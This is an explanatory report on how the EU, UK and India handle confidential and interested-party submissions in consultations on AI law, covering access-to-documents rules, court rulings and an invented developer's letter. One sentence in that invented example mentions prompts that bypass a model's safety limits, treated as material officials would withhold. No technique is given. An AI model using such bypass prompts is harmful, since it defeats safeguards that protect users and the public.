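# Confidential and interested-party submissions in consultations on AI law

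## How governments consult on AI law

In a consultation, a public body formally invites comments on a law, rule or policy before settling it. Governments consult to gather facts they lack, and because objections are easier to deal with while the text can still change. Since 2020, several have consulted on artificial intelligence (AI), covering matters from safety duties for developers to the use of copyright works in training. Respondents include companies that the new rules will bind and others that stand to earn from them.

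A submission is any written input to the body making the rule, whether or not it went through the formal consultation. One example is *Comments on DPIIT Working Paper on Generative AI and Copyright* by SFLC.in, an Indian digital-rights group. DPIIT is the Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade, the part of the Indian government in charge of copyright. SFLC.in objected that a licence the department had proposed would leave creators no way to opt out of AI training. The group published its comments on its own website, but few senders have any duty to do that. When they don't, the public mostly learns what the receiving government chooses to release.

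### Where outsiders can reach a draft law

The first chance to comment is usually a call for evidence, which a government issues before it has written any legal text. In the European Union (EU), the European Commission, the executive body that proposes laws, sets out the procedure in its *'Better regulation' toolbox 2023* (2023). A department publishes a paper of three or four pages on the problem and possible solutions, and takes comments for four weeks. If the proposal needs an impact assessment, a study of its likely costs and benefits, the department must normally also publish a questionnaire that stays open for twelve weeks. A call for evidence collects general views on a document, while a questionnaire collects answers to questions that officials have chosen, which gives them some control over the responses. On very technical subjects, a department may skip the public questionnaire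 and put its questions to selected stakeholders instead.

The Commission publishes the contributions on a web portal called "Have Your Say". It should add a factual summary within eight weeks of the consultation closing and later report how far the final proposal took the views into account. It does not have to reply to contributors individually. The portal is the closest EU equivalent to a public docket, the open file in which US federal agencies keep a proposed rule, the comments on it and the agency's reasons. A docket lets readers compare a company's comment with the final rule and the official explanation.

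*A Simpler, Clearer and Better Enforced EU Rulebook* (April 2026), a communication from the European Commission, loosens the Commission's consultation rules. The Commission will try to consult the public only once on each initiative, by call for evidence or by questionnaire. It may cut the twelve-week minimum by up to six weeks where it runs other consultations on the same subject. For urgent proposals, a call for evidence will in principle be enough, and in extreme cases one commissioner can waive the usual standards. The Commission explained that stakeholders had complained of long, overlapping and repetitive requests. A legal analysis on Verfassungsblog (2026), a forum for constitutional lawyers, concluded that the urgent route in effect suspends the twelve-week minimum.

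A government can appoint outsiders to an expert committee that studies a question and recommends an answer, as India's DPIIT did in April 2025 for generative AI and copyright. According to Mondaq's *Exploring the DPIIT's Working Paper on Generative AI and Copyright*, the members came from two government departments, the legal profession, universities and NASSCOM, the trade association of India's technology industry. The committee heard stakeholders and settled on a recommendation before asking the public for comments. One industry body was therefore represented on the committee while it formed the recommendation, whereas most other people first saw the recommendation when it was published.

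A drafting group goes further, because its members help write the text. The EU used outside experts in this way for its code of practice on general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and power chatbots. The code is voluntary, but the law firm Paul, Weiss points out that the AI Office, the Commission unit that oversees these models, will treat a company that follows the code as meeting the matching duties in the law. The code's wording can therefore matter to a developer about as much as the law's.

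An off-docket contact is a meeting, call or paper that reaches officials outside the formal consultation. Such contacts can be proper, and officials may announce them, but outsiders usually cannot get a record of who said what. While the United Kingdom was consulting on copyright and AI, it also ran roundtables and technical working groups. The government had said from the start, on its consultation page *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, that there would be "wider engagement activity". Its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) draws on the roundtables and working groups as well as on the written responses.

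The Commission's version is the "reality check", a session in which it gathers practical experience of how rules work. In June 2026 more than 60 civil society groups, trade unions and academics signed an open letter, epicenter.works' *A slide away from better regulation, not progress towards it* (2026), objecting among other things that the Commission invites mostly businesses and does so without transparency. The Commission answered that "no single group can dominate policymaking" and that reality checks come on top of public consultation. The Good Lobby, one of the signatories, disagreed. *The Commission's response to our demand* (2026) argues that in the recent "omnibus" packages, each of which amends several laws at once, the Commission skipped wide consultation in favour of formats that suit business. This is a campaign group's view of the packages as a whole, and it does not single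 out the one on AI. Minutes of the sessions would settle much of the argument, and a contributor to Euronews (2026) had asked the Commission in February to publish them, along with summaries of its targeted consultations.

Interested parties can still influence the rules after a parliament votes. Under many EU laws, the Commission then adopts delegated acts, which add to or amend parts of the law, and implementing acts, which make member states apply it in the same way. It takes comments on drafts of both. Standards bodies, in which industry engineers do much of the work, write technical specifications that companies can follow to show that they comply. For general-purpose models, companies can use the code of practice for this purpose until such standards exist. By this stage the public is usually paying less attention, but the companies that must comply still have strong reasons to take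 part.

### Why officials depend on the firms

An interested party is a participant who stands to gain or lose from the outcome, directly or through a funder, client or member. When a government rewrites copyright law, interested parties include companies that train models on novels, the novelists who wrote them, and trade associations that represent either group.

Officials need submissions from interested parties because developers know what data went into a model, what their tests found and what a safeguard costs to run, and publish only part of it. The UK government, for example, still described its evidence on how copyright affects AI development as "limited and uncertain" more than a year after its consultation closed. One cause was that buyers and sellers of training data disclose little about their licensing deals, so officials could not fully judge the deals' effect on the market.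 The government's impact assessment, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), therefore gives only illustrative costs and benefits, and sets out where officials need more evidence.

Sometimes regulators lack a fact that determines whether a rule can work. The EU's code asks developers to obey machine-readable signals that rights holders use to refuse data mining of their work. Several such signals exist and more will follow. The law firm Paul, Weiss noted that it remains unclear whether a developer can technically comply with all of them. The people who run the web crawlers are best placed to know, but they would bear the burden of complying if the answer were yes.

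A company that knows more than officials do can mislead them without lying, by sending the figures that make a duty look expensive and leaving out those that make it look cheap. Officials with no other source will struggle to notice the gap. Publishing the submission is the obvious remedy, since a rival, an academic or a rights holder may know better and can write in to correct it. If the submission stays secret, only the officials can check it, and they asked for it because they lacked the information. There can still be good reasons for secrecy, such as protecting a contract price or not exposing a security weakness, and the law generally allows for some of them.

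Most responses to the British consultation came from rights holders and the creative industries, who, like technology companies, have money at stake and private knowledge, in their case of what licences sell for. A sender's interest does not make a submission wrong, but critics of AI lawmaking worry about capture, in which the regulated firms steer a rule towards their own interests and away from the public's. Supplying one-sided facts is among the easier ways to do this.

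### The European Union, the United Kingdom and India

The EU has the most AI law and the longest record. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, the EU adopted it in June 2024, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024, with its duties applying in stages. The Act bans some uses of AI, puts duties on systems it classes as high-risk and has separate rules for general-purpose models. The Commission published the code of practice for these models on 10 July 2025, after three drafts and about two months late. The duties it covers began on 2 August. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the Commission proposed the package containing the first amendments to the Act on 19 November 2025, and the amendments took effect on 27 July 2026. They postpone key duties,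 ease requirements for certain categories of business and add new prohibitions. They took a little over eight months to go from proposal to law, compared with more than three years for the Act itself. Negotiations ended before the public vote. The text that Parliament passed on 16 June, the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), was already final because the Council, which represents the member states, had committed in a letter of 13 May to accepting it.

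In the United Kingdom, the main case is a consultation on copyright and AI that ran from 17 December 2024 to 25 February 2025. The government offered four options: leave the law alone, require a licence in every case, let developers mine copyright works freely, or let them do so unless the rights holder opted out, with transparency duties attached. It preferred the opt-out. Most of the 11,520 responses rejected it, and on 18 March 2026 the government announced that the opt-out was no longer its preferred way forward. It has not settled on a replacement. In a letter of 13 October 2026, *AI and copyright* (House of Commons, 2026), the chair of the culture committee, Caroline Dinenage, asked which minister was now in charge of the subject and when the government would open a consultation it had planned for that summer on digital replicas, which are AI copies of a person's voice or face.

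India has chosen guidance over a general AI statute for now, and two parts of its government have been consulting in parallel. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) issued a report on AI governance in January 2025 and final guidelines on 5 November. According to AZB & Partners' *MeitY Releases India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), the ministry's top civil servant said the government had deliberately avoided prescriptive regulation at this stage and would consult widely while strengthening existing laws. MeitY did make binding rules on synthetic content, meaning audio, images and video generated or altered by computer. It published a draft in October 2025, and the final rules took effect in February 2026.

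The copyright question went to DPIIT, whose committee released the first part of its working paper in December 2025. The paper proposed a blanket licence that would let developers train on copyright works without asking permission and require them to pay royalties once they launched a commercial product, according to the Free Press Journal's *DPIIT Releases Draft Policy On AI Copyright, Proposes Hybrid Licensing Model* (2025). The department opened comments on 9 December for 30 days and later extended the period by another 30 days, according to Storyboard18's *DPIIT extends consultation on generative AI–copyright framework till February 6* (2026).

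### What the public can see, and what changes the law

All three systems raise the questions of what the public can see of the input officials receive and whether the part it cannot see changes the law.

Who responded to a public consultation is a matter of record, though the answer can differ between stages of the same law. When the Commission asked for views on its own consultation rules, it received 288 submissions and broke them down by type of sender. Business associations and companies sent 122 of them, or 42 percent, and non-governmental organisations sent 65. Outsiders cannot make the same breakdown for a private meeting unless someone publishes the list of attendees.

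Whether a submission is public or confidential does not show how much it influenced the law, since a company may lobby in secret and get nothing, or get all it wants through a published comment. In Britain, the responses were heavily against the opt-out and the government then dropped it, but it is unclear how much the responses contributed to that decision. Ministers also cited gaps in the evidence and fast-moving events abroad, and Parliament was fighting over the same issue while the consultation was still open.

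Tracing influence requires at least an earlier draft, a later draft and the submissions that arrived in between. Paul, Weiss compared the final transparency chapter of the EU's code of practice with the previous draft and found only minor changes, all of which softened the duties on developers. Without the submissions, the two drafts are not enough to establish whether developers asked for these changes, a government or university suggested them, or the drafters made them unprompted.

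## What makes a submission confidential

Officials may refuse to release submissions because they are confidential. In consultations, "confidential" can mean at least five things, each of which protects a different party.

A submission may contain a trade secret, which EU law defines as information that is not generally known, that has commercial value because it is secret, and that its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. A developer's method for filtering training data could qualify. The protection belongs to the company and covers only the secret passage, so officials can black out that passage and publish the rest.

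The public can read an anonymous submission in full but cannot see who wrote it. This protects individuals, such as an illustrator who criticises the studios that hire her. Anonymity is harder to defend for companies, because readers cannot judge a cost estimate without knowing whose costs it describes.

Whistleblowers report wrongdoing they have seen at work. A 2019 EU directive requires the bodies that receive such reports to keep the person's identity secret, and it forbids employers to retaliate. UK law also forbids retaliation but has no equivalent general duty of secrecy. An engineer who tells a consultation that a proposed duty is too weak is only giving an opinion, which neither law protects. If she adds that her employer hid test results from a regulator, that part might qualify for protection. A consultation inbox is still a poor place to send it, since governments expect to publish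 much of what they receive.

Governments often publish a summary of responses without naming the respondents. This protects every respondent, including large companies that never asked for confidentiality, because nobody can compare what respondents told the government with what they say in public. It also protects officials, because outsiders cannot check whether the summary is fair.

Officials can also keep quiet about a paper's existence, which protects both the sender and the recipient. People who don't know about a paper can't easily ask for it. They can request all correspondence between a department and a company, but this works only if officials kept the paper and can find it.

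### EU access law, step by step

The main EU law is the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 1049/2001* (2001), which gives EU citizens, and people and organisations based in the EU, a right of access to documents that the institutions hold, including those they received from others. A company's letter to the Commission falls under the regulation even if the company marked it confidential.

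Requesters need not give a reason. The institution has 15 working days to reply, or 30 in exceptional cases. If it refuses or does not reply, the requester can ask it to reconsider, and can then go to the EU's General Court or the European Ombudsman. The Ombudsman investigates poor administration by EU bodies but cannot force them to act. Transparency complaints, most of them about access to documents, made up 35 percent of the Ombudsman's inquiries in 2025, according to the *Annual Report 2025*.

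To withhold a document, officials must show that it falls under one of the exceptions in Article 4 and explain how its release would do harm. The exceptions for public security, defence, international relations, economic policy and personal privacy are absolute, so officials who find harm need not weigh it against the public interest in release. The European Ombudsman's *The European Commission's refusal to give public access to documents* (2024) describes a request for two years of the trade department's documents on the AI Act, which the Commission answered only after the Ombudsman intervened. The Commission found 14 documents, released ten in full or nearly so, and withheld all or part of the other four to protect international relations and privacy. Officials can also use the privacy exception to withhold lobbyists' names. In 2010 the Court of Justice upheld the Commission's refusal to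 name some of the people at a meeting with a brewers' trade body, because the requester had not shown why it needed the names.

Another exception protects commercial interests, including intellectual property. The courts require a risk of harm that is reasonably foreseeable and not purely hypothetical, so it is not enough that a company wrote the document. Officials sometimes refuse access on little more than that basis. The Irish Times' *The European Commission does not want you to read this article* describes the newspaper's request for letters from Meta, Google and Amazon to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology. Her department's top civil servant refused at first, arguing that the letters contained the companies' positions and views and that releasing them could undermine their commercial interests. The Commission released them on appeal, a year after the request. In one, Nick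 Clegg, then Meta's top lobbyist, blamed "regulatory delays" for Europeans getting AI technology later than others, an argument that technology companies make openly. A Commission spokesman told the newspaper that it releases documents in nearly 80 percent of cases.

Under the decision-making exception, officials can withhold a paper, including one from outside, while a matter is undecided if its release would seriously undermine the institution's decision-making. After the decision, the exception covers only opinions for internal use in the institution's own deliberations and consultations. A lobbying paper does not easily fit that description, so the exception should rarely cover one at that stage, but by then it is too late for opponents to answer the paper.

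The exceptions for commercial interests and decision-making do not apply where there is an "overriding public interest in disclosure". Requesters must show why that interest outweighs the harm without having read the document, and the courts have generally not accepted broad appeals to transparency. Wyatt's *The Anaemic Existence of the Overriding Public Interest in Disclosure* describes the test as weak. People who request papers on a draft law can also cite the regulation's preamble, which calls for wider access when the institutions act as legislators.

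Challenging a refusal in court can take years. Eccles and Brzeziński (2026) report in *EU Commission loses another court case over pesticide doc access* that the General Court ruled in March 2026 for ClientEarth, an environmental law group that the Commission had refused access to documents in 2021. The documents concerned member states' deliberations on approving pesticide ingredients, and the court found the refusal partly unlawful, according to Notre Affaire à Tous' *Tribunal de l'Union européenne, 25 mars 2026, ClientEarth AISBL c. Commission européenne* (2026).

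Officials normally have to examine each document, but for some classes the courts accept a presumption of confidentiality, which lets an institution refuse access without looking at the contents. EU Law Analysis (2025) described the Court as "very understanding" of the Commission's wish to keep many of its non-legislative documents from the public. The European Ombudsman's *Recommendation on the European Commission's refusal to give public access* lists procedures where the courts have accepted a presumption, among them state aid reviews, merger control and fraud investigations. In all of these procedures, special rules already keep outsiders from seeing the file.

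A consultation on a draft law has no such rules, and in 2018 the Court of Justice ruled that the Commission could not presume that impact-assessment papers were confidential. The Commission should therefore examine each submission on a draft AI law individually. In a merger case, it could presume that a paper from the same company was confidential. Privacy International's *How New EU Access to Documents Rules Can Reduce Transparency* describes the campaign group's 2024 request for evidence consultancies and lobbying firms had sent to the competition department on behalf of large technology companies. The Commission refused to release anything, including its own correspondence with Privacy International. The Ombudsman has since opened an inquiry into how the Commission treats unsolicited submissions in merger cases.

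### The Commission's rules of December 2024

The European Commission's (2024) new rules of procedure include its first list of documents that it presumes confidential. The list covers legal advice, competition cases, bids for public contracts, files under the Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms, and the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the most powerful ones, and "comparable administrative procedures". It names neither consultation responses nor the AI Act, but it is open-ended, and the Commission could plausibly argue that it includes files on a developer's compliance with the AI Act. Under the list, requesters get these documents only if they demonstrate an overriding public interest, but the courts have also let them argue that a particular document falls outside the presumption.

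Record-keeping rules may matter more for submissions. Officials must register "important information that is not short-lived", which does not include successive versions of a draft law. The Commission's system deletes unregistered emails after six months. If an official decides that a lobbyist's email is unimportant, the Commission can correctly tell anyone who requests it a year later that it does not hold the email. Unregistered documents count as held only if someone created them in an application that the Commission owns and controls, which seems to exclude messages on Signal or WhatsApp. Messaging apps on work phones must also be set up according to the Commission's security advice on disappearing messages.

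Privacy International mainly objects that no court had recognised a presumption for the two digital laws, although an internal briefing note described the list as codifying existing case law. It also presents the rules as a response to the Commission's defeat in the text-message case. The rules came five months before that judgment, though less than three weeks after the hearing. ClientEarth objects in *New Commission rules undermine public access to environmental information* that the rules prevent access to drafts and unregistered documents and restrict who may request documents.

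In a report that EU Monitor reproduces, the Commission defends the rules by saying they make its policy clearer, more predictable and more consistent, and add to what it publishes without being asked. The rules do commit it to publishing minutes of meetings between interest representatives and commissioners, their staff or managers. The minutes help outsiders learn that a meeting took place, but they would still need to make an access request to see any papers exchanged.

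ClientEarth asked the Commission to repeal the rules in January 2025. The Commission refused in July, and the group sued in September, according to ClientEarth (2025). The case was still before the General Court in June 2026.

### The Commission President's text messages

In May 2022 New York Times journalist Matina Stevi asked the European Commission for all text messages between its president, Ursula von der Leyen, and Pfizer's chief executive since January 2021, a period when the EU was buying COVID-19 vaccines. The Commission replied that it held none. The newspaper and Stevi sued.

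Courts presume that such a reply is true, according to the EU General Court's *Judgment of the General Court* (2025), but a requester can overturn the presumption with relevant and consistent evidence. Stevi had interviewed both people, and the Pfizer chief had told her about the messages. The EU's auditors had also reported that the Commission gave them no information on the early negotiations for its largest vaccine contract.

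The Commission then had to give a plausible explanation of why it could not find the messages. It could not tell the judges where the President's office had looked, whether anyone had searched her phones, or whether someone had deleted the messages. Nor did it explain why messages about buying vaccines had not been important enough to register. On 14 May 2025 the court annulled the refusal and added that institutions cannot make the right of access meaningless by failing to register documents.

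The ruling rests on the Commission's poor explanations. These were enough to decide the case, so the judges did not address the newspaper's arguments about what counts as a document. Verfassungsblog's *Text Messages, Transparency, and the Rule of Law* (2025) criticised this as a missed chance to update the reading of an old law. The European Commission's *Statement by the Commission on the decision by the General Court* stressed that the court had not questioned the Commission's registration policy.

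Stevi never got the messages. Another journalist had asked for them in May 2021. That summer, von der Leyen's head of cabinet read them, decided that they served only to arrange phone calls and did not keep them, according to a Commission letter reported in heise online's *Pfizergate*. PBS's *EU chief's texts to a pharma boss during pandemic were likely erased* reports that the President's office told Stevi's newspaper the old phones had been "formatted and recycled".

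A similar case involved a Signal message about trade that the French President sent von der Leyen in January 2024. Her office left a request for the message unanswered for 15 months, and the app was set to delete messages automatically. The European Ombudsman's *Recommendation on how the European Commission dealt with a request*, of June 2026, found maladministration. The Ombudsman could not establish whether the message was deleted before or after the request arrived, and suggested that officials preserve any document as soon as someone requests it.

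Stevi could overturn the presumption only because a chief executive had talked about his messages in a recorded interview. If a lobbyist texts an official about a draft AI law and neither mentions it, a requester will have no evidence to challenge the reply that no document exists.

### X's risk assessment

The DSA requires the largest platforms to assess each year the risks their services create, such as the spread of illegal content. They send the report to the Commission and later publish it, and they may remove confidential information before publishing it. X, formerly Twitter, submitted its first report in September 2023. A journalist asked for it two weeks later, and the Commission refused in order to protect X's commercial interests. He asked the Commission to reconsider, but it did not reply until June 2024, when it was already investigating X. This time it relied on a presumption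 that the investigation file was confidential, and it did not assess the report individually.

The Commission argued that only the parties may see a DSA file, much as in competition cases, and that companies would become reluctant to cooperate if outsiders could read what they sent. It added that if X did not respond when consulted, officials would have to judge which parts were sensitive. It also classed the interest in scrutinising X's compliance as private.

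The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission's refusal to give public access* (2026) rejected all of this. Platforms have to publish these reports, so they cannot expect everything in them to stay secret. If the risk that a company might stop sharing information were reason enough to refuse access, officials could never release any document written by an outsider. The Ombudsman confirmed a finding of maladministration on 7 May 2026, but the Commission had already declined to follow her recommendation. By then X had published a redacted version, and the journalist was still asking for the redacted parts. During the inquiry, the Commission also defended its refusal by citing its December 2024 rules as recognising the presumption, but it had written those rules six months after the refusal.

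The Commission's worry about cooperation is more serious for consultations than for X's report. Platforms must report to the Commission or risk fines, as the Ombudsman pointed out, but no company has to answer a consultation. A company that expects officials to release its cost data could leave the data out.

### UK access law and the consultation form

In the United Kingdom, the Freedom of Information Act 2000 lets anyone ask public authorities for information they hold. Section 41 exempts information that an authority received from someone else if releasing it would make the authority liable for breach of confidence. The information must be confidential by nature, and the authority must have received it in circumstances that created a duty to keep it secret. Marking a letter "confidential" is not enough if its arguments are already public. The exemption is absolute, but the public interest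 still matters because it is a defence to a claim for breach of confidence.

Section 43 exempts trade secrets. It also exempts information whose release would harm, or would be likely to harm, someone's commercial interests. Section 35 exempts information held by a government department that relates to the formulation or development of policy. Officials don't have to show harm to use section 35, so it seems broader than the EU's decision-making exception. However, statistics that informed a decision lose this protection once the government has made the decision.

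Both sections are subject to a public-interest test that favours requesters more than the EU's does. A department may withhold information only if the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in release. If the two are equal, it must release the information, whereas in the EU the document stays secret. British requesters can also complain to the Information Commissioner, who, unlike the European Ombudsman, can order an authority to release information. British policy on copyright and AI is still unsettled, so a department could argue that section 35 applies.

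The Intellectual Property Office's consultation *Copyright and AI* (2024) did not promise secrecy. It said the government would publish a summary and warned respondents that their response, "along with your name and/or organisation may be made public". Respondents who considered information confidential or sensitive had to say so in writing. If someone later asked for that information, officials would treat the request "individually and in line with any request to maintain confidentiality". That wording might help a company argue that officials had accepted a duty of confidence, but what they can withhold still depends on the Act. India's IT ministry, by contrast, has promised to keep whole submissions secret.

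British officials knew who most of the senders were, because the online form for the consultation on copyright and AI began by asking for a name, an email address and an organisation. *Response Submitted to Consultation on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (Keller, 2025), published for the Open Future Foundation, reproduces these questions.

The standard form on the EU's Have Your Say portal asks respondents whether they want to be public or anonymous. If individuals choose anonymity, the portal leaves out their names but still publishes their country and their text as they sent it. If organisations choose it, the portal leaves out only the name of the person who filled in the form. It still publishes the organisation's name, size and country, and its number in the EU's lobby register if it has one. A company with confidential information must therefore leave it out or send it separately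 to the department running the consultation, unless officials accept two versions, one redacted for publication.

### An invented submission, part by part

Suppose Quillmere, an invented AI developer, emails the same letter to the European Commission and to a British department, both of which are considering a rule that would require outside safety tests for large models. Every page is marked "confidential". While both are still deciding, a journalist asks for the letter. Neither EU nor UK law allows officials to withhold the whole letter just because parts of it are sensitive, so they have to go through it section by section.

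The letter puts the cost of training Quillmere's latest model at €80 million, broken down into chips, electricity and staff. Rivals and suppliers could use the breakdown in negotiations, and officials could lawfully withhold it in both places as commercial information. The case for withholding the total is weaker, and it fails if the company has already given the figure to investors. The public also has a good reason to check the total, because Quillmere is using it to argue that it cannot afford the tests. The breakdown will lose its protection with time, since EU courts generally treat commercial data as historical after five years unless the company shows that it still matters.

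The next item is a set of prompts that bypass the model's safety limits, a weakness Quillmere has not yet fixed. Officials should withhold the prompts. If the flaw could help someone cause serious harm, the Commission can invoke the public security exception. The courts allow institutions "a wide discretion" in applying it, in the words of a judgment reproduced by Statewatch, and no public interest overrides it. The British department could use the Act's exemption for information that would hinder the prevention of crime, but that exemption does carry a public-interest test. Once Quillmere fixes the flaw, most of the reason for secrecy disappears. Officials could disclose immediately that a company arguing against outside tests has an unfixed flaw, provided that this does not help attackers.

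Quillmere wants an exemption for models trained with less than a certain amount of computing power. This is a lobbying position, like those in the letters to Virkkunen, and the Commission should release it. To refuse while the rule is undecided, the Commission would have to show that release would seriously undermine its decision-making, which is hard to argue when the portal publishes similar demands from other companies. The British department has a better chance of withholding the demand under section 35 while the policy is still being made, but it would have to show that the public interest in withholding it outweighs the public interest in releasing it. If Quillmere mentions in the letter that it is about to launch an unannounced model just below the threshold, officials could black out that detail.

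The forecast that the rule would eliminate 3,000 jobs in the industry is not a trade secret either. Officials should release the forecast and its method, because other respondents may be able to correct it. The British department might again invoke section 35, but if the forecast counts as statistical information, it would lose that protection after the decision. Officials could withhold a passage on commercial grounds only if it revealed a private fact on which the forecast was based, such as Quillmere's unannounced plan to close an office.

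The named customer is a hospital group that uses the model to sort patient referrals. If the contract is secret and disclosing it would harm either side, officials can replace the name with "a hospital group" and leave the rest of the passage readable. If Quillmere advertises the customer on its website, the name is already public and doesn't need protection. In the UK, a public hospital's dealings with suppliers are also harder to keep secret than a private firm's, because the hospital itself has to answer access requests. If the letter also names a manager at the hospital, officials would have to consider that person's privacy separately.

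## Blanket confidentiality in India's consultations

On 3 January 2025, MeitY, India's IT ministry, published draft rules to put the country's 2023 data protection law into effect and invited comments through a government website until 18 February. The official notice, MeitY's *Draft Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025, published for public consultation* (2025), commits the ministry not to link comments publicly to their senders, and to hold them "in fiduciary capacity" so that people can comment freely. A fiduciary must act for another person's benefit, as a trustee does. The ministry also told respondents that their submissions "shall not be disclosed to any one", according to WebJosh's *IT Ministry notifies draft rules under data protection law* (2025). The ministry said it would publish a summary, without names, once the rules were final.

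India promised respondents blanket confidentiality, meaning it would withhold every submission whatever it contained. Respondents did not have to ask for this or mark any passage as sensitive, so a trade association's request for a later deadline got the same protection as a trade secret. Advocacy groups objected and called for the comments to be made public, according to Outlook India's *Explained* (2025).

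The final rules came out in November 2025. According to PIB (2025), the government's press office, the ministry received 6,915 inputs from start-ups, industry bodies, civil society groups, government departments and citizens, which "played a key role" in shaping the rules. The total and the list of sender types don't show what the industry bodies asked for or whether they got it. It is unclear whether the ministry published the promised summary.

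Hunton's *CIPL Submits Response to India's Draft Digital Personal Data Protection Rules* (2025) says the law firm's policy centre asked for the rules to start in stages and was particularly concerned about the rule on verifiable consent. The final rules included a phased timetable. However, the draft had already set a later start for most duties on companies, with the date left blank, so the centre was asking for something the ministry had at least partly planned. Because the ministry kept submissions confidential, the public can't see who argued for how long a delay.

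### The consultations on AI

It is less clear whether the same promise covered the ministry's consultations on AI. Three days after the data protection draft, MeitY asked for comments on a report about AI governance. A subcommittee the ministry set up in November 2023 had written the report, according to the Centre for Internet & Society (2025), an Indian research group. The Internet Freedom Foundation (2025), which campaigns for digital rights, complained that the ministry at first allowed only 20 days, took comments only through an online form and published the documents only in English. The ministry extended the deadline. The foundation also asked the ministry to publish all submissions and let people reply to them, which suggests the foundation did not expect this to happen otherwise.

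A minister told the lower house of Parliament on 19 March that the government had received over 100 suggestions, according to Storyboard18's *Public consultation on AI governance guidelines development completed* (2025). In July the government formed a new committee to draft the final guidelines, which LexisNexis' *India's new AI governance guidelines push hands-off approach* (2025) describes as "significantly changed" from the January version. S. Krishnan, the ministry's top civil servant, wrote of "consistent dialogue" between government, experts, industry and civil society in his foreword to MeitY's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025). Outsiders can compare the January and final versions, but they can't tell whether the changes came from the suggestions, the new committee or conversations in between.

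Some senders made their suggestions public, including the Centre for Internet & Society and Access Now (2025), an international digital-rights group. Access Now thanked the ministry for including it in an October 2024 roundtable on AI safety, so the ministry's meetings were not only for businesses.

Fifteen days after the ministry issued its final rules on synthetic content in February 2026, Krishnan told platforms at a closed-door meeting that they should have started changing their products when the draft came out in October, because the government had made its intent clear. MediaNama (2026), an Indian news site on technology policy, found no public record that the ministry had told companies this between October and February, and filed an access request. If companies should have acted on the October draft, the ministry seems to have considered the main duties settled before it read the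 comments, although officials often expect companies to prepare early.

MeitY's promise of confidentiality does not bind DPIIT, which issued the copyright working paper. SFLC.in published its comments on the paper. Anyone who wants to read unpublished comments can file an access request, and the same law governs requests to both departments.

### What Indian access law exempts

The Right to Information Act 2005 gives citizens access to information that public authorities hold, including information they obtained from private bodies. Applicants need not give a reason. If an official refuses, the applicant can appeal to a more senior official and then to the Central Information Commission, which can order release.

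Two of the exemptions in Section 8 are directly relevant to consultations. Clause (d) lets officials withhold commercial confidences, trade secrets and intellectual property if release would harm someone's competitive position. Clause (e) exempts information that a person holds "in his fiduciary relationship". Neither exemption applies if the authority is satisfied that the larger public interest warrants release.

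Under clause (e), officials only have to establish a fiduciary relationship. They don't have to identify a harm, as clause (d) requires, or point to anything sensitive in the document. Clause (e) is therefore very useful to a ministry that wants to withhold everything.

If Quillmere, the invented AI developer, had sent its letter to MeitY, clause (d) would probably protect the breakdown of training costs but not the request to exempt smaller models, and officials would have to go through the letter section by section, as in Europe. If clause (e) applied, they could withhold the whole letter without reviewing each section.

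Section 8(2) of the Act also says that an authority may release exempt information if the public interest in disclosure outweighs the harm. Most exemptions, including clause (e), lapse after 20 years, so even if the ministry's legal position were right, its promise not to disclose the 2025 comments to anyone would expire in 2045.

### Whether a ministry can be a fiduciary

India's Supreme Court has repeatedly ruled on what a fiduciary is. The first of the main cases, *Central Board of Secondary Education & Anr. Vs. Aditya Bandopadhyay & Ors* (2011), began when a school pupil who was disappointed with his marks asked to see his examination papers. The board refused, partly because its by-laws barred inspection and partly because it claimed to hold the papers as a fiduciary.

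The court rejected both arguments. Under section 22, the Act overrides anything inconsistent in other laws, so a by-law could not take away the pupil's right of access. The board had to show that an exemption in the Act applied. A promise in a consultation notice can hardly override the Act if a by-law cannot, so MeitY would also have to show that it is a fiduciary.

The judges held that clause (e) covers people who act for "a specific beneficiary or beneficiaries", such as a trustee, a guardian, a lawyer or a doctor. They accepted that one could call a government a fiduciary for its citizens "in a philosophical and very wide sense", but said that clause (e) does not use the word that way. This is a serious problem for the ministry, because its relationship with people who comment on its rules looks much more like a government's relationship with its citizens than a trustee's with a beneficiary.

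The Supreme Court of India (2015) went further in a case about the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank and regulator of commercial banks. Citizens had asked it for the names of the largest loan defaulters and for details of fines on banks. The Reserve Bank answered that it had received the information as a fiduciary for the banks. The judges said it had to uphold the public interest, not the interests of individual banks, and had no legal duty to maximise any bank's benefit. They criticised it for "attaching an additional 'fiduciary' label" to a statutory duty. MeitY is in much the same position towards a company that comments on data protection rules, because it is supposed to write the rules for everyone.

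In a dispute over information about the court's own judges, a larger bench of the Supreme Court of India (2019) said that a fiduciary must avoid conflicts of interest, take no profit from the position, show undivided loyalty and keep confidences. MeitY could keep confidences, but it could not show undivided loyalty to all 6,915 contributors, because some wanted stricter consent rules and others wanted looser ones.

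The ministry can point out that part of the 2015 ruling doesn't apply to consultation comments. The judges said that information supplied under a legal duty, such as the information banks must give the Reserve Bank, is not fiduciary, but nobody has to answer a consultation. The finding that a regulator serves the public still applies.

A better argument for the ministry comes from the 2011 judgment, where the court's example of a fiduciary was an employer who asks an employee for personal details, to be kept in confidence. MeitY also asked for information and promised secrecy. But a company's comment on a draft rule is an attempt to change the law for other people, unlike an employee's home address, which concerns only the employee.

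The 2019 judges also accepted that a relationship can be fiduciary for one particular act and not otherwise. MeitY could therefore claim to be a fiduciary only for the names of individuals who asked it to protect them. This claim is plausible but much narrower than the one in the notice.

Ordinary confidentiality rules would protect some of the same information. If a third party supplied information and treated it as confidential, section 11 of the Act requires officials to notify that party, consider its objections and weigh the public interest before they release anything. The 2019 judges added that the test is whether a reasonable person would regard the information as confidential, so labelling it confidential is not enough, and information that is already public fails. Officials have to read a submission before they can apply that test to it.

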